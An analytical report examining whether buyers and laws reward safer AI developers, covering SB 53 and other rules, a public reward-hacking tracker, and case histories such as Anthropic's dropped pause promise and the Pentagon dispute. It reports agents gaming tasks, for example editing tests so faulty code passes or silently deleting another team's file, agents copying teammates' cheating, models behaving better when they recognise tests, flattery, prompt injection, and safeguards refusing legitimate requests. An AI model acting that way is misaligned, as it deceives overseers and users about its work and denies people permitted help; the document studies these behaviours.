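Buyers can reward a safer developer only if they can tell which one it is, and that depends largely on what laws and outside tests reveal. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they plan to prevent a catastrophe, but does not require figures that customers could compare across developers. Private testers have begun to publish such figures, though mostly for everyday misbehaviour.

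### What the laws make public

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for such risks and what they do about them. When they release a new frontier model (one of the most powerful), they must also summarise their risk assessment and say how much outsiders took part in it.

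Each developer chooses its own tests, so the results are hard to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and another reports 95%. The second model may be safer if its developer used much trickier requests.

Serious incidents would be easier to compare, but developers report them to California in confidence, usually within 15 days. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries without names, so state officials may know which developer has the worse record even though its customers don't.

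SB 53 makes some promises more believable. A developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, faces a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so bad publicity probably matters more. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law allows offsetting but makes some of it visible. Researchers could follow these frameworks for several years and check whether developers relax their limits after safety methods improve.

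New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Prompt reports help officials respond, but they help buyers only if the state discloses which developers filed them.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Buyers could learn from an audit whether a developer did what it said it would. But if auditors mainly check each company against its own framework, a company with lax rules can pass as easily as one with strict rules.

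The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act's rules on these models. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Developers send their full safety reports to the Commission and publish summaries only when doing so would help assess or reduce the risk.

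The code normally requires outside testing of the most powerful models. A developer can skip this if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or safer. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on tests of the relevant abilities, apart from minor increases. The exemption could reward a developer for keeping a safety gain, but few flagship models would qualify.

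| Rules | Could a buyer use them to compare two developers? | What a safer developer gains, apart from avoiding fines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It could compare their promises, but not their risk | Promises that customers have more reason to believe |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | It could see who kept their promises, if the findings are public | An outsider's confirmation |
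| EU code of practice | Only roughly, from summaries | Less outside testing for models that are no more capable |

None of these rules rewards a developer with a faster release or more sales for reducing tail risk further than it promised in its framework. Like any fixed standard, they still let developers use any additional safety gains to increase speed and capability.

### A public test of cheating

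Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, gives buyers results that are much easier to compare. The company writes its own tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

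An agent can cheat by tampering with whatever scores its work, by crossing a boundary it should respect, or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats the purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

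The scenarios give agents a chance to cheat, which many real tasks presumably don't. The last column below assumes that a company runs 200 tasks a month, 20 of which give agents that chance.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Cheats a month in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 1.6 |
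| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 13 |

A company that noticed every cheat would soon see that Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse than Neon, even without a public test. It would need much longer to see a difference between Astra and Fable. The tracker is most useful for small differences like this and for cheating that customers don't notice, such as an agent editing a test so that its faulty code passes.

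The scores are also too uncertain for a buyer to conclude much from a gap of two or three points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, the same as Fable, but Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

A buyer can't rely on the developer's name. Google sells both Neon and Flash, the name it uses for its faster, cheaper models, and Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Customers who choose Anthropic for its reputation but stay on the older Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs, get more cheating than they would from Neon, Google's best model.

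The gap at Google might mean that Google found a way to reduce cheating after it built Flash, or that it spends less on safety training for cheap models. Google could help settle this by saying whether the method it used for Neon would work on Flash, and what that would cost. If the fix is cheap and Google doesn't apply it, that would suggest Flash's customers aren't giving it much reason to do so.

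### Has any buyer acted on the scores?

No buyer is yet known to have switched models because of the tracker, but by December 5 it had been public for only four days. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will lead developers to compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The article says the tracker should also help businesses judge the risk of using particular models.

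Usage records from a marketplace such as OpenRouter could show within months whether this is happening. If buyers care about the scores, Flash should lose customers after December 1 to models with similar prices and abilities but less cheating. The comparison would be imperfect, because Google may replace Flash for other reasons.

Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, which could allow a cleaner test of whether published scores win customers. It could publish the first results for a random half of the models a month before the rest. If models with good published scores gained customers during that month, and equally good models with unpublished scores didn't, publishing the scores would be the likely cause.

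### How far a low score carries over

The ranking changes with the test. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, two Gemini 4 models did best. InternetUA reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against one and 2.5% against the other, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company might sensibly prefer Google's models for an agent that reads email from strangers and OpenAI's for one that edits the company's own code.

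Even tests of the same fault can rank developers differently. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's models and 7.8% to 9.1% for Anthropic's, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so both results could be right. It also calls its figures lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

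*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while models can still solve the task honestly.

A buyer that gives an agent harder tasks because it scored low for cheating may lose some of the safety it paid for. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If 10% of the tasks a company gives it are hard, the company can expect 1.4 cheats per 100 tasks. If the company raises that share to 50%, it can expect 3.

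Agents that work together may also behave worse than tests of single agents suggest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

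This matters more as teams get bigger. If 50 agents each have a 0.8% chance of cheating, independently, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. At 4.1%, it is about 88%. Vaid's results suggest that other agents would then copy the cheating. So a company using large teams may gain less from choosing the better model than the scores imply.

Buyers can also reduce cheating themselves. In Thaman's tests, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. A buyer that can make such changes cheaply has less reason to pay extra for an agent that cheats less.

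### Does reliability keep up with capability?

If customers reward reliability, it should improve along with capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two sets of tasks to test 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose, but reliability improved only slightly.

They measure reliability separately from accuracy. One measure is consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

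(2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at nine of ten tasks and always fails at the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, so its consistency is 0.64. A company can learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but has to check all of the second agent's work.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether their confidence matched their success. The leading developers all scored about the same, which suggests that none had used reliability to gain an advantage over the others. Yet users did seem to want reliability. The paper cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

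This is evidence against the optimistic view, but it is weaker than it looks. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% makes far fewer mistakes that its user would notice, even if its consistency hardly changes, and Rabanser and colleagues count that improvement as accuracy rather than reliability. Reliability may also be hard to improve, however much customers would pay for it. The study dates from February 2026, and some behaviour has improved in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheats less than Opus 5.

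The study also scores safety, by which it means limiting the damage when an agent breaks a rule such as a ban on deleting data. The score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe breach in 1%. Since no breach can count for more than four minor ones, the score can't represent a disaster that is a million times worse.

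Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide the risk of rare, severe failures. They recommend treating safety as a separate limit that an agent must not breach. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would learn nothing about severe failures.

### What an outside review can say about tail risk

METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developer didn't intend. METR had far better information than an ordinary customer because it read an internal version that included material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

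In October, METR gave its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

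In Trammell's model, the risk was low because of limited capability (C) rather than a high level of safety (S). The finding is reassuring about the models METR considered, but it is little evidence about the next, more capable ones. It also gives a buyer no reason to prefer Anthropic, since a careless developer with equally limited models could have received the same verdict.

A test that might miss the problem should barely change a buyer's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously dangerous. A review would pass 90% of safe models, but also 60% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

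(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%.

These numbers are invented. If the review passed only 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%, and a pass would be worth paying for. A developer that wanted credit for lower tail risk would therefore benefit from better ways to detect that risk, even if its own models sometimes did badly.

Examples left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who read only that report would have been somewhat misled. SB 53 also relies on summaries that developers write themselves, so readers of those summaries could be misled in the same way.

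Outside reviewers with more access can disagree with a company more specifically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

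Anthropic may have gained little commercially from allowing these reviews, because a rival that allows none avoids the criticism. In theory, customers should suspect any developer that refuses a review of hiding something, which would push all but the worst developers to accept one, but only if customers notice who hasn't been reviewed. Illinois's compulsory audits avoid the problem, provided buyers can see the findings.

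Buyers also have to trust the reviewer. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and an evaluator may still judge a developer leniently for fear of losing future access.

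METR's criticism shows that evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still be blunt. But if developers can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than average. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it has a different conflict of interest because it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### Training to the test

Once customers pay attention to a score, developers have a reason to raise it whether or not the model's behaviour improves. Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards created the same incentive. AI developers can raise a score by training a model on the test questions or very similar ones, and may do so by accident if the questions are online. Agents can also look up the answers during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents doing this on public benchmark tasks when it reviewed past test runs.

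A developer can also benefit from luck. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 implies a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model that all cheat 5% of the time, and privately runs each on a test with that much random error. The lowest score will be about 2% on average. If the developer releases the version with that score and advertises it, cheating will seem to have fallen by more than half when it hasn't changed.

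The usual response is to keep the test questions hidden. If an outsider ran the chosen version on new scenarios, its expected score would return to 5%. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes cheating harder, but a developer could still do it, because a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, which receive the questions whenever someone tests it. The developer would have to pick them out from millions of other requests, and a tester can make that harder by using ordinary-looking accounts.

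Keeping tests secret doesn't help against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Testers also have to spot the cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes counts of cheating more dependable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

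Training to a test isn't always bad. If a developer trains an agent not to delete other teams' files and it becomes more careful in general, customers get the safety that the score indicates. A tester could check whether improvements carry over in this way by keeping some of the kinds of cheating it tests for entirely secret. If a new model reduces cheating from 20% of runs to 5% on the published kinds, but from 20% to 15% on the secret kinds, about a third of the improvement has carried over.

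Each secret test loses some of its value once the tester describes it, so testers need a steady supply of new ones. But new tests make it harder to see whether models are getting safer, because a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 8% could mean a worse model or a harder test. Testers can solve this by also running older models on the new test, provided developers keep those models available.

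## Case histories: what AI developers did

Since early 2025, the leading AI developers have loosened safety policies, held models back and withdrawn an update that flattered its users. One of them lost the US military as a customer. For each decision, it helps to ask what the safety gain or restraint was, what the developer did next and how customers responded. No case can show what would have happened if the developer had decided differently.

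Most of the cases involve restraint rather than a new safety method. A developer may gladly announce that it delayed a model, but it has little reason to announce that a new safeguard let it launch a month early.

### What Anthropic tells customers and investors

People who sell to businesses lend some support to Amodei's claim that businesses value trust and reliability. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, by which she meant that it does what they ask and rarely makes things up.

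Jensen was describing visible failures. A customer could want what she described and still have no opinion on whether Claude might help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, that its emphasis on safety may attract businesses and that a safety lapse could do it disproportionate harm. Both statements fit the optimistic view. But the company also said that delaying or limiting releases could slow its gains in capability relative to its rivals.

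Whether delaying a model for safety work pays for itself depends on how much a lapse would cost. Suppose Anthropic has a 5% chance each year of a lapse that would cost it 20% of a year's revenue. At its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, safety work that halved that chance would be worth about $340 million a year. If the work delays a new model by six weeks, and the model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay costs about $785 million in sales, so the company would lose money by being careful. If the lapse would cost half a year's revenue instead, halving the chance is worth $850 million a year, and the delay pays for itself. Only the revenue figure is real. The other inputs are hypothetical, and Anthropic's managers may not know their true values either.

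Anthropic may also keep an unprofitable safeguard. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. This makes Anthropic a poor test of whether commercial demand protects safety gains, because its leaders can protect them for other reasons.

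### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

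Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger level. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

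Other statements emphasized competition more. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

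Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the full argument. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument may well be right. But if customers had been willing to reward a pause, Anthropic would have had much less to fear from competitors that kept going. Its decision suggests that it didn't expect customers to do so.

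Some promises in Anthropic's new policy depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
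| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay if necessary |

A close race against at least one careless rival falls outside both rows, although that is where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. (If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.)

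Customers, most of whom had probably never read the policy, had little visible reaction to the change. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the next quarter, so any customers who left over the change were too few to show in the total.

The old policy seems to have improved safety somewhat. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and that it deployed them in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Tech Trenches' more critical *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the promise to pause as the policy's one real brake and points out that Anthropic was worth only about $4 billion when it made that promise.

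Anthropic changed the policy before reaching its higher levels, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused once pausing became expensive. Even if it had paused, the old rule set a fixed standard, so the company could still have used later safety gains to build more capable models.

### Slowing down alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic committed itself only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would require the rest of the industry and, for legal reasons, help from governments.

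Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. He says the company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wants to limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it had warned about.

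Eleven weeks later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that no particular incident prompted the decision.

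This is the clearest case of a developer giving up speed for safety without a law requiring it. How much Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate, because it may make up some of the time later and can use its chips for other work in the meantime, including serving customers.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one Amodei wants for all developers. The difference is a rough measure of how much safety Anthropic gives up because of competition, though Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and Anthropic may extend them.

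Amodei's proposals for legislation show the same pattern. They include a ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The ban closely resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, but it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The rise is weak evidence that safety is profitable. The shares had been volatile since they began trading less than two weeks earlier, and investors may have liked something else in the essay, such as the prospect of laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Customers waiting for a better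 coding agent might also be less pleased than investors, who don't have to use the product.

### Where the pressure to be safe comes from

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's good practices can spread through an industry. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that, almost without fail, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers have a similar effect only "sometimes".

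That is a notable concession from someone who sells AI to businesses. If Amodei is right, developers may keep some safety measures that customers don't care about because skilled researchers want to work for a responsible developer. This pressure could also protect measures that customers can't see, since researchers know much more than customers do about what happens inside a developer.

But employees' influence has limits. The State of AI cites a researcher named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation for safety and has since left. Coxon said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

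Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Outsiders could judge these claims better if the company published a list of such decisions, including those where it chose revenue.

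### Limited releases and unwanted refusals

Developers can also release a model but limit who may use it or what it will do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at finding flaws in software, the company offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could start repairing their systems before attackers had similar tools. Many other businesses would presumably have paid for it, so Anthropic gave up some sales to reduce tail risk, and most of the benefit went to people who weren't its customers.

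A later decision, by contrast, loosened safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), customers complained that the first versions of Mythos and its sister model, Fable, refused too many legitimate requests. In September, Anthropic released updated versions whose safeguards restrict responses less often. The company said these interventions would fall by 85% on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity questions.

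Anthropic's change to the safeguard may or may not have used up a safety gain. If the old safeguard intervened 10,000 times a month on biology questions, and 100 of those questions were really dangerous, an 85% cut would leave 1,500 interventions. Anthropic could reach that number in two ways.

| Safeguard | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9,900 | 100 |
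| New version that is better at telling them apart | 1,400 | 100 |
| New version that is simply less strict | 1,485 | 15 |

In the second row, customers get a better product and nobody else is in more danger. In the third, 85 dangerous questions a month get through. But customers with ordinary questions would be equally happy with either new version, because they could hardly tell the two apart. To find out which row is closer to the truth, an outsider would have to give both versions the same set of dangerous questions.

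Anthropic at first required businesses to let it store their data so that it could check for misuse. After customers objected, it introduced a system designed to monitor their use for safety without storing the data. If the new system works as well as the old one, the complaints led to a better safeguard without a loss of safety.

In the same week, OpenAI sounded more cautious. It said only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first, and warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Customers could see such disruptions, though most couldn't see the safeguards' benefit. Astra still sold well enough for Mowshowitz to count it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth. Customers may have accepted the safeguards because Astra was so capable, and OpenAI might have sold even more without them.

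So two companies with similar customers changed their safeguards in opposite directions. One explanation is that Anthropic had started out stricter than its customers would tolerate. Another is that OpenAI had just found a more serious danger. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and Axios describes them as trying to please investors and reassure governments at the same time.

### A customer that punished restrictions

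In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused because it did not want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *AI, at a Crossroads* notes that the government has rarely applied this label to American companies and that the Pentagon also banned its contractors from using Claude. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

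Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

This is strong evidence that a large buyer can punish a developer for its restrictions. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, which made them unusually easy to see. A buyer that can't see tail risk won't reward a developer for reducing it, but it will notice if the measures used to reduce that risk get in its way.

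The Pentagon is an unusual customer, though. An ordinary business that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't order its other suppliers to do the same. The contract's maximum value equals only about a day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so most of the danger to the company came from what other customers might do.

The effect on those customers is uncertain. In court papers filed in March, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking a judge to stop those actions, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm. In the prospectus, it warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

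Growth like that could still hide a large loss. If Anthropic would have earned $12.6 billion in the second quarter without the dispute instead of $11.6 billion, the dispute cost it $1 billion, and nobody outside the company could tell. Comparing customers that do business with the Pentagon with similar customers that don't would give a better estimate. The comparison would have to end in early June, because on June 12 the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Customers who left after that may have done so only because they needed a working model.

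Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's order. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from one day to the next, while downloads of Claude rose 51%. These people were reacting to a stand on principle that made front-page news, and few safety measures get that much coverage. The figures also cover a single day and only include individuals, most of whom spend far less than a business.

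### OpenAI and the users who missed GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

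The case supports both views. Before the release, OpenAI gave more weight to evidence of what users liked than to its testers' doubts, as one would expect from the experiments on flattery. After the release, the fault became visible to the public and OpenAI corrected it within days. Public ridicule may have influenced that decision more than lost sales did, because three days is too short for many subscribers to leave.

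When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users disliked the change, and some protested that they had lost a warm companion or a good writing partner. Within days, OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again.

In February 2026, OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite another round of protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because most people used the free version and couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, but a company can lose that many occasional users without much effect on its revenue.

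The protests don't prove that users wanted flattery. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also differed in tone, speed and writing style, and people who had grown attached to one model might have objected to any replacement. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by offering a version of GPT-4o with the same warm tone but less flattery, and counting how many protesters were satisfied. The protesters were also mostly individuals rather than businesses, which may care more about accurate advice.

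### Lowering safeguards when a rival does

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

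These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI copy the least careful company. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the competitor gets more dangerous. Suppose OpenAI's model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and weaker safeguards would raise this to 2%. If no other model is dangerous, the overall risk doubles. If a competitor's model already has an independent 10% chance a year of causing one, the overall risk rises from 10.9% to 11.8%. OpenAI might not consider that increase meaningful, even though weakening its safeguards adds almost as much risk as in the first case.

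The rise could be even smaller if the danger came from criminals, because they could already use the competitor's model. This is the best argument for the clause, but it is weaker for accidents, since a second unsafe model can cause an accident whatever the first one does.

The clause shows that OpenAI thought it might need to respond to a less careful competitor, though it is a plan and doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened anything. If the company had expected customers to punish that competitor, it would have had less reason to add the clause.

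### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closest to a test of whether a developer can sell AI while ranking badly on safety. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in its AI Safety Index, compared with a C+ for Anthropic, the highest grade. In the same month, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI less than a week later.

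Grok's spectacular public failure didn't stop the Pentagon from awarding the contract. The Pentagon had probably been preparing it for months, so the timing doesn't show approval of Grok's behaviour. Soon afterwards, Grok Code Fast 1 became the most popular coding model on OpenRouter, but several coding tools offered it free at first, so its popularity is weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

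Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Most of the victims were not xAI's customers, so they could not punish it by leaving. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, other governments opened investigations, and xAI restricted its image tools. The pressure came from regulators and the public, as it did when California took Cruise's taxis off the road. During the same weeks, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

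The Pentagon welcomed xAI, which had a poor safety record, and the next month banned another developer over its restrictions. But politics affected both decisions, and xAI might have won far more business customers with a better record. Buyers that rejected Grok for safety reasons had no need to announce it. Gray Swan's finding that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs is too recent to compare with sales.

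### What a few famous companies can't settle

An optimist could reasonably cite Anthropic as the main example. It has marketed itself on safety from the start and accepted a government ban rather than drop two restrictions, yet it still took the largest share of business spending on AI models, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. It could afford to delay a model partly because of its commercial success. If its reputation for safety helped win customers, then demand for safety helped make the delay possible.

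A pessimist would point to cases where safety got in the way of sales. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and named competition as one reason. It made its safeguards intervene less after customers complained, and it is willing to wait much longer before using new models for research if its rivals must wait too. On this reading, safety is part of Anthropic's brand, but the company limits how much capability it will give up for safety.

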